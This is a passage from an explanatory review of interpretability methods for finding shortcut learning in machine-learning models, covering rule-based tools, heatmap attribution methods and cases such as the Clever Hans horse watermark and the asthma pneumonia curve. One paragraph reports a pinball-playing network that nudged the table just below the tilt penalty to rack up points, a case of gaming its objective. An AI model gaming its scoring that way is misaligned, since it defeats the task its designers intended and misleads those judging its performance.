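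Asthma is a yes-or-no feature, so its "curve" has just two levels. The level for patients with asthma was lower, so the model treated asthma as protection against dying of pneumonia. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) recounts that Caruana and colleagues checked the data and concluded that the likely cause was the prompt and aggressive treatment that patients with asthma typically get for lung problems.

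A test set would not reveal the problem, as some invented numbers show. Suppose 10% of other patients die, and 15% of asthmatic patients would die with ordinary care, but fast treatment lowers this to 5%. Among 1,000 asthmatic patients in a test set from the same hospitals, about 50 die, as the model predicts. A model that gave them the same 10% risk as other patients would predict 100 deaths and look less accurate. If the hospitals then relied on the first model and gave asthmatic patients ordinary care, about 150 in 1,000 would die.

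In this example, using the model causes a concept shift. Plots of unlabelled data could miss it, but a doctor who reads the asthma curve can suspect the problem before anyone uses the model. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for HealthCare*, Caruana adds that earlier, more complex pneumonia models were not used because nobody could find and remove surprising patterns like this one.

Removing such a pattern is harder than spotting it. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* suggests adding a feature for the care a patient received and retraining, after which the model would probably show that asthma itself raises the risk. This works only if someone recorded the care. *GAM Changer* (2021) and its successor, *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), describe a tool for editing the curves by hand. The developers, whose team included a physician, changed asthma's contribution to match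 average risk. With the invented numbers above, this raises the prediction from 5% to 10%, which is safer but still below the 15% that untreated patients would face. The developers also smoothed a sudden jump in the age curve, where the predicted likelihood of death rose by 4.89% between the ages of 86 and 87, but they note that finding the true effect of age would take causal experiments.

*Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) keeps such edits closer to the data. The user draws a more plausible curve and gets back the closest curve from a model that fits the data nearly as well as the best one. In one example with diabetes data, the result was a blend of the old curve and the requested one. This approach suits cases of underspecification, where many rules fit about equally well. It would probably not help with asthma, because the records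 show fewer deaths among asthmatic patients.

### Nearly ten thousand rules about fishing boats

A doctor can look at every curve of an additive model with a few dozen features, but a random forest has too many rules for anyone to read them all. *Interactive Visual Exploration of Rule-Based Model Logic* (Andrienko, Andrienko and Kathirgamanathan, 2026) presents RuleSense, a method for finding the rules that deserve attention. Its main example is a forest of 100 trees that classifies a fishing vessel's activity as forward movement, trawling, entering or leaving port, or anchoring. The forest uses nine features of the vessel's track, which describe its speed, the shape of its path and its distance from port. It contained 9,939 different rules and was right on 99.33% of 4,798 labelled test cases.

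The overview has one grid per activity, with a row for each feature and a column for each range of values. The darker a cell, the more rules for that activity include that range. A bar beside each row shows how many of the rules use the feature. The overview requires no data, and it counts rare rules as much as common ones. Andrienko and colleagues prefer equal weighting because a rule that affects few cases can still be dangerous. However, the grid doesn't show which rules decide most of the predictions.

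The grid for anchoring showed mostly low speeds, as one would expect. The smallest distance from port is recorded as a logarithm, so the dark cells in the middle of its scale stood for very short distances. An analyst who forgot this would have read them as medium to high distances, which make no sense for anchored boats, and reported a flaw that didn't exist.

Filters let the analyst test particular expectations. For example, a rule for entering or leaving port should use the distance from port. Hiding every port rule that uses this distance left 144 port rules without it.

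RuleSense also searches for contradictions, which it defines as pairs of rules where one has strictly broader conditions than the other but a different prediction. An invented example is "anchoring if slower than 2 km/h" and "trawling if slower than 2 km/h and far from port". *Re-interpreting rules interpretability* (Adilova, Kamp and colleagues, 2023), which RuleSense builds on, calls the narrower rule an exception, and exceptions can be sensible. Contradictions are also normal in a random forest because its trees learn from different samples. The search doesn't find rules that overlap only partly. It found 113 contradictory rules in the vessel model, and another search found 311 redundant ones. Removing them all left 9,515 rules.

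The last component groups conditions that tend to occur together. It borrows topic modelling from text analysis, where an algorithm finds sets of words that often appear in the same documents. Here each rule is a document and each condition is a word:

1. Divide the range of each feature into four intervals that contain roughly equal numbers of conditions.
2. Replace each condition by a code for the intervals it touches. A minimum speed of 5.145 or more becomes 0011, because it touches only the upper two.
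3. Run the algorithm with different numbers of topics, and choose a number at which most rules belong clearly to at least one topic.

The vessel model yielded 13 topics. One, which combined low speed, a winding path and a short distance from port, covered most of the anchoring rules. But a notable share of the port rules belonged to topics with larger distances from port, which pointed to the same weakness the filter had revealed.

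Andrienko and colleagues then removed the rules that they considered illogical:

| Prediction | What looked wrong | Rules removed |
|---|---|---|
| Entering or leaving port | No condition on distance from port | 144 |
| Entering or leaving port | No limit on the smallest distance from port | 353 |
| Entering or leaving port | Vessel must stay more than about 0.9 km from port | 53 |
| Anchoring | No upper limit on speed | 53 |
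| Trawling | Minimum speed of 9.95 km/h or more | 7 |
| Forward movement | No condition on speed, and almost any trend in distance from the start allowed | 2 |

The researchers checked the effect on 4,798 labelled cases, the same number as in the test set. Accuracy fell from 99.35% to 99.33%, a difference of one additional error. The error was on a vessel 3.7 km from port labelled "entering or leaving port", and they suspect the label is wrong.

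The check shows that the model doesn't need these 612 rules on data like the test data. It doesn't show that the rules would have failed on other data, which was the reason for removing them. In a forest of 100 trees, a strange rule casts one vote in a hundred, so the other trees can outvote it whether it is right or wrong. The trawling rules are the exception, because they applied to a handful of the labelled cases and were mostly wrong on them. To test the other rules, the researchers would need labelled tracks on which those rules change the result, perhaps from other ports or fleets. They advise against removing rules without representative labelled data.

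### What an epidemiologist saw in a COVID-19 model

RuleSense's other example is a random forest that predicts the next level of COVID-19 incidence, from 1 to 4, in Spanish provinces. Its features are earlier incidence, people's mobility in the preceding six weeks, and the number of days since the pandemic began. The data run from April 2020 to May 2021. The model was right on 91.45% of 468 labelled cases. The researchers cut its 7,173 rules to 4,097 by removing contradictory and redundant ones, but they don't report the accuracy of the smaller set.

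The displays suggested that mobility was of secondary importance. Most rules used mobility from only one or two of the six weeks, and selecting rules by whether they included it hardly changed the mix of predictions. In a 90-minute session, an epidemiologist who knew the Spanish epidemic well confirmed that the patterns matched its main phases.

The same expert also noticed that the model treated incidence figures from several weeks as separate facts, so its rules didn't capture whether cases were rising or falling. The expert suspected that mobility looked weak because the data left out travel between regions. Both are useful ideas for improving the model, but Andrienko and colleagues don't report retraining it to test them. They also concede that the epidemiologist needed their help throughout the session and that an expert without a background in machine learning would struggle alone.

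Four machine-learning experts judged the vessel example from a slide deck, without using the software. One thought the overview was good at exposing spurious correlations, but nobody tested whether an expert could find a flaw without already knowing where it was.

### Searching 81,000 rules for the odd ones

Filtering works when the analyst already knows what to look for. *RuleExplorer* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is designed to bring unusual rules to the analyst's attention automatically. It fits a simple logistic regression that predicts each rule's output from its conditions. A rule's anomaly score is 1 − p, where p is the probability the regression assigns to the rule's actual output. For example, a rule that approves a loan where similar rules reject it gets a high score.

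The first screen shows 80 rules, chosen to match the full model's predictions as closely as possible while including some anomalous rules. When the analyst selects a few of them, the tool loads nearby rules, so the analyst can still reach those missing from the first screen. On six public datasets, the first 80 rules agreed with the full model on 83.5% to 97.4% of test cases, which means they disagreed with it on about one case in six on the worst dataset.

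A bank account manager and a data scientist used the tool on a credit-card model with 7,085 rules. The most anomalous rule approved young, single, unemployed applicants. It was based on one applicant, an 18-year-old with ten years of work experience. The manager changed that applicant's label to "rejected". The next rule approved people with some debt, a low credit score and a driving licence. Most of the applicants it covered also had some income and no earlier defaults, and the manager thought this was the real reason they were approved. Of the 20 most anomalous rules, the two experts traced 2 to wrong labels and 16 to spurious associations.

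After they corrected inconsistent labels and added training examples, accuracy rose in steps from 83.6% to 88.6% on 500 test cases. This is some evidence that odd rules point to real problems. But nearly two-thirds of the test cases were synthetic, and the same two people had labelled them, so part of the gain may only mean that the model's outputs matched the manager's judgments more closely.

The anomaly score can also miss shortcuts, because it measures how much a rule differs from the model's other rules, not how much it differs from reality. If a forest relied on the hospital tag throughout, rules about the tag would be normal for that model and would get low scores.

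### Rules that imitate a black box

Because a neural network has no list of rules to display, *RuleMatrix* (Ming, Qu and Bertini, 2018) fits a rule list to the network's predictions. It estimates the distribution of the training data, draws artificial cases from that distribution, labels them with the network's predictions, and trains a rule list on these labeled cases. The display has one row per rule and one column per feature.

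The measure of success is fidelity, the share of cases on which the rule list R gives the same answer as the original model F:

fidelity(R) = (number of cases x with R(x) = F(x)) / (number of all cases).

Across seven datasets and four models, average fidelity ranged from 86.8% to 97.9%. Adding more artificial cases generally raised fidelity but made the rule lists much longer. The display shows each rule's fidelity and colours it green above 80%, so a green rule can still disagree with the network on almost one case in five.

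A list can have high fidelity and still work differently from the network. Adilova and colleagues object that an imitation has a different logic from the original and shows only another way to reach similar predictions. Suppose the hospital's network used only the tag, and that tag and sign agreed on 95% of the collected images. The rule "ill if the sign is present" would then have a fidelity of 95%, and a doctor would approve of it, although the network doesn't use the sign. At a hospital where tag and sign are unrelated and each appears on half the images, the fidelity would drop to 50%. Artificial cases drawn from the training distribution would not expose the mistake, because tag and sign would rarely disagree in them.

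Ming and colleagues used their display to improve a network that predicts diabetes. In the display, they found 62 patients without clear indicators, for whom the network was right only 56% of the time. Adding 31 copies of records from this group to the training data raised average test accuracy over ten runs from 72.4% to 75.5%, or about six more patients out of 192. They report no comparison with adding copies of 31 randomly chosen records. In a separate study, nine participants correctly answered 103 of 108 questions about the display. The questions tested whether participants could read the rules and their error rates, but not whether they could recognise a rule that would fail elsewhere. Ming and colleagues say that experts in fields such as health care have yet to test the method fully.

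### Flowers that nobody has seen

A rule can be right for every example in a dataset and still cover a large area where there are no examples. A classic dataset gives the measurements of 150 irises from three species. The rule that a flower is setosa if its petals are narrower than 0.8 cm is correct for all 150. But the longest setosa petal in the data measures 1.9 cm, and the rule would also label a flower with petals 0.5 cm wide and 8 cm long as setosa. On a plot of petal length against width, the setosa region is a strip with no upper limit on length. Test flowers from the same collection can't show whether the rule is right for such long, narrow petals.

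People also extend categories beyond the examples, but they become less confident further out. Eleven computer science students rated their confidence, from 0 to 10, that flowers within wider and wider ovals belonged to one of two species. Their average ratings fell from about 9.7 for the innermost ovals to about 6 for the outermost. They were still very confident about two points outside the outlines of the known groups. A rating of 6 is some way from refusing to answer, and the students were not botanists, so the result shows caution but not necessarily good judgement.

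A display can show where there is no data by drawing each rule's conditions over the data, as RuleMatrix does with a small histogram in every cell. But each histogram shows only one feature, and a combination of ordinary values can be just as far from the training data as an extreme value.

### Implausible rules that hold and plausible ones that fail

All these tools rely on the assumption that a rule which looks wrong to an expert is likely to fail. Li and colleagues describe a case in which it did. A stock trader examined a model with 81,000 rules that predicted price movements over the next seven days. One rule predicted a rise although several indicators suggested a stable price, and he noticed that it applied to banks. Banks had been growing in the training period, from April 2020 to April 2023, but the pattern was absent from the test data. Testing could reveal the rule's failure only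 because the test data came from a later period, the following four months. When the trader removed the industry feature and retrained the model, accuracy on bank stocks rose from 48.9% to 51.2%.

But a surprising rule can also be true. *Neural Additive Models* reports a model of deaths in intensive care that predicts a lower risk for patients admitted for AIDS than for others. Like the asthma rule, this sounds wrong, but the paper presents it as correct. Someone admitted for AIDS was probably not admitted for another, more dangerous condition. An expert who deleted the rule would make the model worse for the patients it was built for.

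The AIDS rule and the asthma rule look alike on the screen, and ordinary test data would support both. They differ in how hospitals would use the predictions. Comparing patients who are already in intensive care doesn't change why they were admitted, whereas sending asthmatic patients home takes away the treatment that kept them alive. The AIDS rule would also fail if someone applied it to the general population. The curve doesn't show what produced the pattern or whether it will persist where the model is used, and an expert needs to know both to judge either rule.

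Plausible rules can also fail, and they are harder to catch because people are less likely to question them. In the invented hospital, a doctor would approve of the sign rule, but its accuracy falls to 50% if the sign loses its connection with illness. The COVID-19 model may be a real example. About four-fifths of its rules include the number of days since the pandemic began, and the epidemiologist found that they matched the known course of events. These rules are reasonable as a description of the past, but in a forecast for the summer of 2021, every date would lie beyond the training data. The forest would still apply its rules for that spring, regardless of what vaccines and new variants had changed since.

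## Shortcuts found in heatmaps of image models

People can read an if-then rule or a curve because its inputs have names, such as age or distance from port. An image model's inputs are pixel values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them, and no doctor could judge a rule about any single one. With a heatmap, the viewer can recognise what the coloured part of the image shows, such as a hospital tag. Nobody needs to have recorded the tag in a table beforehand, or even thought of it. But this works only if someone looks at the right image and the colours reflect what the model really uses.

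### Four ways to compute the colours

An attribution method is a procedure that computes the importance scores behind a heatmap. Let f(x) be the model's score for one class, such as "horse", on an image x with pixels x₁, x₂ and so on. The simplest method takes the gradient of the score:

importance of pixel i = |∂f/∂xᵢ|.

This is how fast the score changes when pixel i gets slightly brighter or darker. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) object in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* that it measures what would change the score, not what produced it. They computed gradient maps for networks that had learned to play Breakout, a video game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The maps highlighted the area around the ball more than the ball itself, because moving the ball there would have changed the prediction most.

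Gradients can also miss a feature entirely. Suppose a score adds 1 for a tag and 1 for the outline of a horse but never rises above 1. In an image with both, a slight change to either leaves the score at 1, so both gradients are zero. Integrated gradients avoid this by starting from a blank image x′, often a black one, and gradually fading in the real image:

importance of pixel i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

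Here α runs from 0 for the blank image to 1 for the real one. The importance scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the model's scores for the two images. In the example, the model's score rises during the first half of the fade, and the tag and the outline get 0.5 each. The importance scores also depend on the choice of blank image. A pixel that is black in both images always gets zero, so if the blank image were black, black lettering would stay uncoloured however much the model relied on it.

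Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer of a network, where a coarse grid has replaced the pixels. For each learned pattern k, this layer records how strongly the pattern appears in every cell (u, v) of the grid. With Z cells and Aᵏ(u, v) for the recorded strength, Grad-CAM computes

αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂f/∂Aᵏ(u, v), summed over all cells, and

heat(u, v) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ(u, v)).

The weight αₖ is the average effect of pattern k on the score. The second line adds up the weighted patterns in each cell and keeps only evidence in favour of the class. The resulting maps are easy to read but blurry. In a ResNet-50, an image 224 pixels wide shrinks to a grid of 7 by 7 cells, so a small tag shares its cell with whatever is next to it.

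Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) takes the output score and passes it back through the network, one layer at a time. A neuron j with relevance Rⱼ divides it among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ, with zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ,

where xᵢ is the activation of neuron i and wᵢⱼ is the weight of its connection to neuron j. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the output.

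In a small example network, two inputs, a tag patch with value 2 and a horse patch with value 1, feed two hidden neurons, A and B. Both neurons have an activation of 3. The output is twice A plus B, which is 9, so A has a relevance of 6 and B has a relevance of 3.

| Hidden neuron | Its relevance | Contribution of the tag patch | Contribution of the horse patch | Relevance passed to the tag | Relevance passed to the horse |
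|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 2 × 0.5 = 1 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 9 | | | 5 | 4 |

LRP ranks the tag first, giving it 5 of the 9 points. The gradient ranks the horse first, at 4 against 2.5 for the tag, because a small change to the horse patch would move the score more. Both calculations are correct, but a viewer who confused them would misjudge the network.

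Real networks also have negative weights, so contributions can almost cancel and leave a denominator near zero. LRP therefore comes in variants. One adds a small constant to the denominator, another passes positive and negative contributions back separately, and a third spreads the relevance evenly over a neuron's inputs. Lapuschkin and colleagues used different variants for different models. The even spreading made one model's heatmaps visibly coarser, so what a viewer sees depends partly on the method as well as the model.

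### The mark on the horse pictures

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two models on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs of 20 kinds of object. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that applies a linear rule to a statistical summary of small image patches. The other was a deep neural network pretrained on the much larger ImageNet collection.

The scores showed no sign of a problem with horses. They are average precisions, which are high when a model ranks images that contain an object above those that don't. Over all 20 categories, the deep network scored 72.1% and the older model 60.0%, but on horses the gap was only 81.6% to 80.5%. From these scores alone, the older model would have seemed especially good at recognizing horses.

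The deep network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector model's highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a small copyright mark. The marked pictures all came from one online collection of horse photographs. About a fifth of the horse images in both the training and test sets had such a mark, so relying on it did not hurt the test score. Researchers had used the benchmark for years without noticing the marks. Lapuschkin and colleagues suspect that people who checked the photographs looked at the animals and ignored the corners.

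To test the suspicion, they erased the mark from a horse picture. The Fisher vector model no longer recognised the horse, whereas the deep network's output hardly changed. The Fisher vector model also correctly found no horse in a picture of a sports car on a green meadow, but found one after they pasted in the mark. They show such edits for only a few pictures, but they also compared test images with and without the mark. The Fisher vector model found a considerably larger share of the horses in marked images than in unmarked ones, while the mark made little difference to the deep network.

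The mark can't fully explain a score of 80%, because four-fifths of the horse images don't have it. Many of the images without the mark came from show-jumping events, and in those the Fisher vector model's heatmaps highlighted the hurdles. The same model recognised boats by the water below them, and it classified a shipwreck on land as an aeroplane. Water is a less clear-cut case than the mark because most boats are on water, so the rule would keep working on many new photographs and fail mainly in places like dry docks.

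Heatmaps can also rule out a suspected shortcut. Both models did better on horse pictures with hurdles, but the deep network's heatmaps highlighted the jumping horse and the rider's knees rather than the hurdles. It did better on these pictures because horses photographed from the front in mid-jump are easy to recognise.

Papers in this field usually call such shortcuts the Clever Hans effect. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) traces the term to a horse named Hans that seemed to understand questions but was responding to the questioner's facial expressions. Hans could not answer when he couldn't see the face, so hiding it tests for a shortcut in much the same way as erasing the mark.

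*Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) found the effect again with a different heatmap method, which separates stable highlights from random ones. One of its heatmaps highlights the watermark and another highlights the rider. But the paper used the same collection of photographs, and the researchers already knew about the watermark, so the result is weak evidence of how well a viewer would spot an unknown flaw.

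Heatmaps also don't show why a model relies on the areas they highlight. Lapuschkin and colleagues examined a network that played a pinball video game better than people do, and its heatmaps highlighted the scoring switches but not the flippers. They understood why only when they watched the games. The network never used the flippers. It nudged the table, gently enough to avoid the tilt penalty, so that the ball repeatedly ran over a switch. A real pinball machine would probably end the game after a few such nudges.

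### Sorting heatmaps by computer

Nobody can look carefully at thousands of heatmaps. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in the same paper, sorts them into groups so that a person need only look at a few:

1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every image of one class.
2. Shrink each heatmap to a grid of 20 by 20 cells by adding up the relevance in each cell.
3. Link each heatmap to its nearest neighbours, about log(n) of them if there are n heatmaps.
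4. Use the pattern of links to estimate how many groups there are, and assign each heatmap to a group.
5. Have a person inspect the unusual groups, starting with the classes whose heatmaps separate most clearly.

Step 4 relies on a matrix called the normalised Laplacian,

L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2).

W contains a 1 for each linked pair of heatmaps and 0 elsewhere, D has each heatmap's number of links on its diagonal, and I is the identity matrix. L has one zero eigenvalue for each completely separate group of heatmaps. For example, four heatmaps that form two separate linked pairs give the eigenvalues 0, 0, 2 and 2. Adding one link between the pairs changes these to 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2. The biggest jump still comes after the second eigenvalue, which suggests two loosely connected groups.

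SpRAy sorted the Fisher vector model's heatmaps for horse images into four groups. One group highlighted the horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two highlighted the copyright mark, one in upright pictures and one in wide pictures. When the researchers clustered the photographs themselves, or the deep network's heatmaps, they got a single connected group, so the marked pictures stood out only because of how the Fisher vector model used them.

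The team already knew about the mark, so finding it tested SpRAy against a known answer. SpRAy also found a pattern in the aeroplane class that the team had not known about. The deep network accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded each photograph by repeating the pixels at its edges. For aeroplanes, this usually produced plain blue strips above and below the picture. SpRAy separated out a small group of aeroplane heatmaps that highlighted these strips. The researchers had missed this pattern when they went through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand.

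They then tried other ways of making the images square, including mirroring the edges, cropping, and filling the strips with random noise. Each one lowered the network's score for "aeroplane", and noise lowered it most. Even filling the strips with plain sky blue lowered it, so the network may have used something more specific than a uniform border. For most aeroplanes, however, the heatmaps concentrated on the aircraft, so the strips were not the network's main evidence.

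SpRAy compares heatmaps cell by cell, so it is well suited to finding a mark that always appears in the same corner. If a hospital tag could appear anywhere on an X-ray, SpRAy might scatter its heatmaps over many groups. If a model used the same feature in the same place in every image of a class, the heatmaps would form a single group, and there would be no jump in the eigenvalues to alert the researcher. Experiments with planted shortcuts could measure how often SpRAy fails in these ways.

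### One flaw, many later uses

Developers now seldom train an image model from scratch. They often start from a model that someone else trained on a huge collection of images without class labels. This model turns each image into a list of numbers, called its representation, and similar images should get similar representations. The developers then fit a small classifier to the representations of their own labelled images. If the original model relies on the wrong features, every classifier built on it may rely on them too.

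Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for such problems in several widely used models. The team includes some of the researchers behind the horse case. An ordinary heatmap explains a class score, but these models have no classes, so the researchers explained the similarity between two images instead. Their method, BiLRP, applies LRP to each number in both representations and multiplies the results:

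BiLRP = Σₖ LRP(Φₖ(x)) ⊗ LRP(Φₖ(x′)),

where Φₖ(x) is the k-th number in the representation of image x, and ⊗ means that every region of one image is paired with every region of the other. If a tag accounts for 80% of some number in one image and 90% of it in the other, the pair "tag and tag" gets 72% of that number's contribution to the similarity. The display draws lines between the pairs of regions that matter most.

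They first examined PubMedCLIP, a model for medical images. They trained a classifier on top of it to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, and its accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. All the positive images came from one online collection, while most of the negative ones came from an older American archive. The classifier got every test image from the archive right. On the online collection alone, its accuracy was 75.2%, and it wrongly flagged 40% of the patients without COVID-19. BiLRP showed that PubMedCLIP treated pairs of COVID-19 images as similar because both had writing on them.

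The forty per cent figure is based on only 25 negative test images from that collection, so it amounts to about ten patients. The drop shows that the classifier did badly once it could no longer tell the classes apart by source. The two collections probably also differ in ways other than the writing, so it is unclear how much of the drop was due to the writing.

The evidence is better for three general-purpose models, CLIP, SimCLR and BarlowTwins. Some photographs of garbage trucks had a logo in the lower left corner, and CLIP's similarity scores relied on it, while the other two models relied on the truck. For photographs of fish, all three relied on the people and hardly at all on the fish. Kauffmann and colleagues then measured accuracy on images where these features no longer helped. They pasted the logo into every truck picture, and for the fish they kept only pictures with people and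 balanced the classes.

| Test images | CLIP | SimCLR | BarlowTwins | Network trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks, original | 85.0% | 74.8% | 80.2% | 83.8% |
| Trucks, logo on every image | 80.5% | 74.5% | 80.2% | 83.2% |
| Fish, original | 86.5% | 82.2% | 83.1% | 86.2% |
| Fish, only images with people | 83.8% | 78.6% | 75.6% | 84.2% |

The truck results match the heatmaps well. CLIP lost 4.5 points, while the two models that had relied on the truck lost almost nothing. The fish results are harder to interpret, since the network trained with labels also lost 2 points, perhaps because people hide part of the fish. Therefore, only the larger losses of SimCLR and BarlowTwins clearly point to a problem with their training.

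Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these flaws mainly to how the models learn. CLIP learns to match pictures with their captions, and writing and faces help it do that. SimCLR and BarlowTwins learn to recognise that two crops come from the same photograph, and a person in the middle is often enough to do so. Relying on these features works in the original training but becomes a mistake when a later dataset happens to have writing or people mostly in one class.

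The researchers also repaired CLIP without retraining it. They removed the parts of an early layer that responded most to text, and the model then scored 85.2% on the original truck images and 85.0% when every image had the logo. This supports the diagnosis more strongly than the heatmap alone, because removing the suspected cause also removed the effect.

PubMedCLIP is a specialised version of CLIP and inherits its reliance on writing. BIFOLD's *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, an article from the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, calls such base models a single point of failure. The experiments support this for a handful of tasks, but they don't show how many of the classifiers built on CLIP are affected in practice.

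### A flaw with no location

In the same paper, Kauffmann and colleagues describe a case in which an ordinary heatmap was not enough. They examined a detector of manufacturing defects trained only on pictures of faultless products. It compares a new picture with the most similar training pictures, pixel by pixel, and raises an alarm if the difference is large. Its F1 score, which combines the share of defects found with the share of alarms that are justified, averaged 0.92 out of a possible 1 across five types of product.

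The heatmaps mostly highlighted the defects, with some background colour that was hard to interpret. The researchers then split the relevance by frequency to separate smooth areas from fine grain. Much of the unexplained colour came from fine grain, which has nothing to do with defects.

To see whether this mattered, they replaced the program that shrinks the photographs with one that smooths them properly. The pictures got better, but the F1 score fell to 0.80 and the share of missed defects rose from 4% to 26%, because without the grain the detector rated every product as more normal. The score of PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector, fell from 0.92 to 0.85. Blurring the images before detection raised the two scores under the new conditions to 0.93 and 0.96. The software change was simulated, but a factory might install such an update routinely.

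### Grouping images by the highlighted content

Xuan, Ono and colleagues (2024), in *AttributionScanner*, present a tool that sorts heatmaps much as SpRAy does but groups images by what the heatmap highlights instead of where. A convolutional network describes each cell of its coarse grid by a vector of numbers, F(i, j). The tool averages these vectors, giving more weight to the cells that Grad-CAM highlights:

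F_W = Σ W(i, j) F(i, j), where the weights W(i, j) add up to 1.

Averaging discards position, so two images with a highlighted mouth can end up close together even if the mouths are in different places. The tool projects the averages onto a map with UMAP and divides the map into slices, which are groups of similar images. For each slice, it generates a synthetic picture of the features the images share. A user who recognises a problem in a slice labels it "spurious", and the tool uses distance on the map to estimate how likely the other slices are to have a similar problem.

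In the first case study, machine-learning experts examined a network that predicted whether people in celebrity photographs had grey hair. Its overall accuracy was 98.03%. In some slices of the data, the heatmaps highlighted hair, as they should. In others, they highlighted mouths or eyes. The network was 100% accurate on several of these slices, so searching through its errors would never have revealed them. In another slice, the heatmaps highlighted the background, and accuracy was only 72.41%. The experts also found mislabelled images.

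Using the mouth to predict grey hair is less obviously a mistake than using a copyright mark would be. Skin around the mouth shows age, and older people more often have grey hair. This link would hold in many other image collections, though the rule would still fail for a young person with grey hair.

The second case used Waterbirds, a dataset in which researchers had pasted 95% of the training set's waterbirds onto water backgrounds and 95% of its landbirds onto land backgrounds. The experts found slices in which the heatmaps highlighted the background. They already knew about this bias, so the case shows that the tool can display it but not that someone unaware of the bias would discover it using the tool.

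Xuan and colleagues then added random noise to the highlighted regions of the spurious slices and retrained the networks. Accuracy on the birds rose from 85.74% to 89.57% when they used only the slices the experts had labelled, and to 90.41% when they added the tool's own estimates. Accuracy on hair stayed at about 98%. Other measurements suggested that both networks now relied less on the wrong regions, but the researchers made them by adding noise to such regions, and the networks had been retrained on similar images. The gain on the birds is better evidence, though a comparison with retraining on noise in random places would have made it more convincing.

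Ten machine-learning experts who were not among the authors tried the tool on both cases. Eight strongly agreed that it helped them validate models, and all ten said they would like to use it again. They had no other tool to compare it with, and the paper doesn't report how many problems each expert found or missed.

### Searches that find nothing

The horse mark, the blue strips, the logo and the mouths show that shortcuts exist in ordinary models and public collections, and that people can discover them in heatmaps. We can't tell from these examples how often a search succeeds, because a team that finds nothing doesn't know whether its model is sound or whether it overlooked the flaw, and has little to publish either way. The same 20 published discoveries could come from 25 searches of flawed models, a success rate of 80%, or from 1,000, a success rate of 2%.

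The blue strips are a rare public example of a failure, known only because a second method succeeded. False alarms are as hard to count as such failures, since few people write about a suspicious highlight that turned out to be harmless.

In *ESCAPE*, Ahn, Xu and colleagues (2023) could count misses because they had put the spurious associations into the training data themselves. Their tool starts from misclassified images and uses concepts instead of heatmaps. For example, the user compares cats that the model classified as dogs with cats that it classified correctly. If many of the misclassified cats are on grass, the user cuts the images into segments, selects about ten patches of grass, and names the group "grass".

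The average of the network's internal activations for these patches is the concept's vector, v. For an image with activations a, the association with grass is the cosine of the angle between the two,

a·v / (|a| |v|).

After some normalising and ranking, the tool adds up the associations for dogs in the training data and subtracts those for cats. The result shows whether grass is associated more with dogs than with cats. A second measure shows how much the model's score changes when the activations move in the direction of v, and therefore whether grass influences the errors. A concept that scores high on both is a likely shortcut.

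Two experts in predictive modelling tried it on a set of cat and dog pictures in which dogs often appeared with grass or people, and cats with cages. They suspected all three associations. When one expert looked more closely at "cage", the images closest to the concept also showed tiles, leashes and rugs. The network had apparently learned striped and grid-like patterns in general, so "cage" was too narrow a name for the feature. Removing only the cages from the training pictures would have fixed only part of the problem.

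In a controlled comparison, 22 students with experience in machine learning or statistics looked for the planted associations. Half used ESCAPE, while the others had a table of correct and incorrect predictions and a list of the images with the model's confidence.

| Planted association | Found with ESCAPE | Found with the simple tool |
|---|---|---|
| Cages with cats | 8 of 11 | 2 of 11 |
| Grass with dogs | 7 of 11 | 1 of 11 |
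| People with dogs | 6 of 11 | 4 of 11 |
| Red or pink objects with cats | 1 of 11 | 0 of 11 |
| Jeans or sky blue with dogs | 0 of 11 | 1 of 11 |

The tool clearly helped with cages and grass, but the difference for people could easily be due to chance. Even with ESCAPE, the students found only 22 of a possible 55 associations, or 40%, although they knew they were looking for systematic errors and had just been introduced to the software. They did worst on the two associations that were weakest in the training data.

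Starting from errors works well when a shortcut causes some errors on the test set. At the invented hospital, the tag rule misclassifies only the healthy people whose images have a tag, so comparing them side by side with the healthy people it classifies correctly would make the tag hard to miss. But if the tag had appeared on every ill patient's image and on no healthy person's, the rule would have made no errors on the test set, leaving nothing to compare.

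## Checking a suspected shortcut with altered inputs and outside data

The heatmaps of the horse photographs pointed to a copyright mark. Lapuschkin and colleagues got the best evidence by erasing the mark, after which the model stopped recognising the horse. An analyst can test most visual suspicions in the same way, by altering the suspected feature and measuring how much the predictions change. This shows whether the model uses the feature. To check whether the model works elsewhere, whatever features it uses, the analyst can also score it on external test data, which are labelled examples from a different source, such as another hospital.

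### What each result means

An input altered in one respect is called a counterfactual input. Let f(x) be the model's probability of illness for image x, and let x′ be the same image without the hospital tag. Over n tagged images, the average effect of the tag is

effect = (1/n) Σ [f(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ′)].

At the invented hospital, removing the tag would change every "ill" output to "healthy" if the model followed the tag rule, and would change nothing if it followed the sign rule. The analyst doesn't need to know who is ill, because the test compares the same model's outputs with and without the tag.

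A small effect doesn't prove that the model ignores the tag, though. Suppose the model predicts illness if it finds either the tag or the sign. Among ill patients with a tag, 85% also show the sign, so removing the tag changes only 15% of the predictions. Adding a tag to the untagged images of healthy people would change 85% of them to "ill". It is therefore worth testing both removal and addition, especially on images where nothing else would lead the model to the same prediction.

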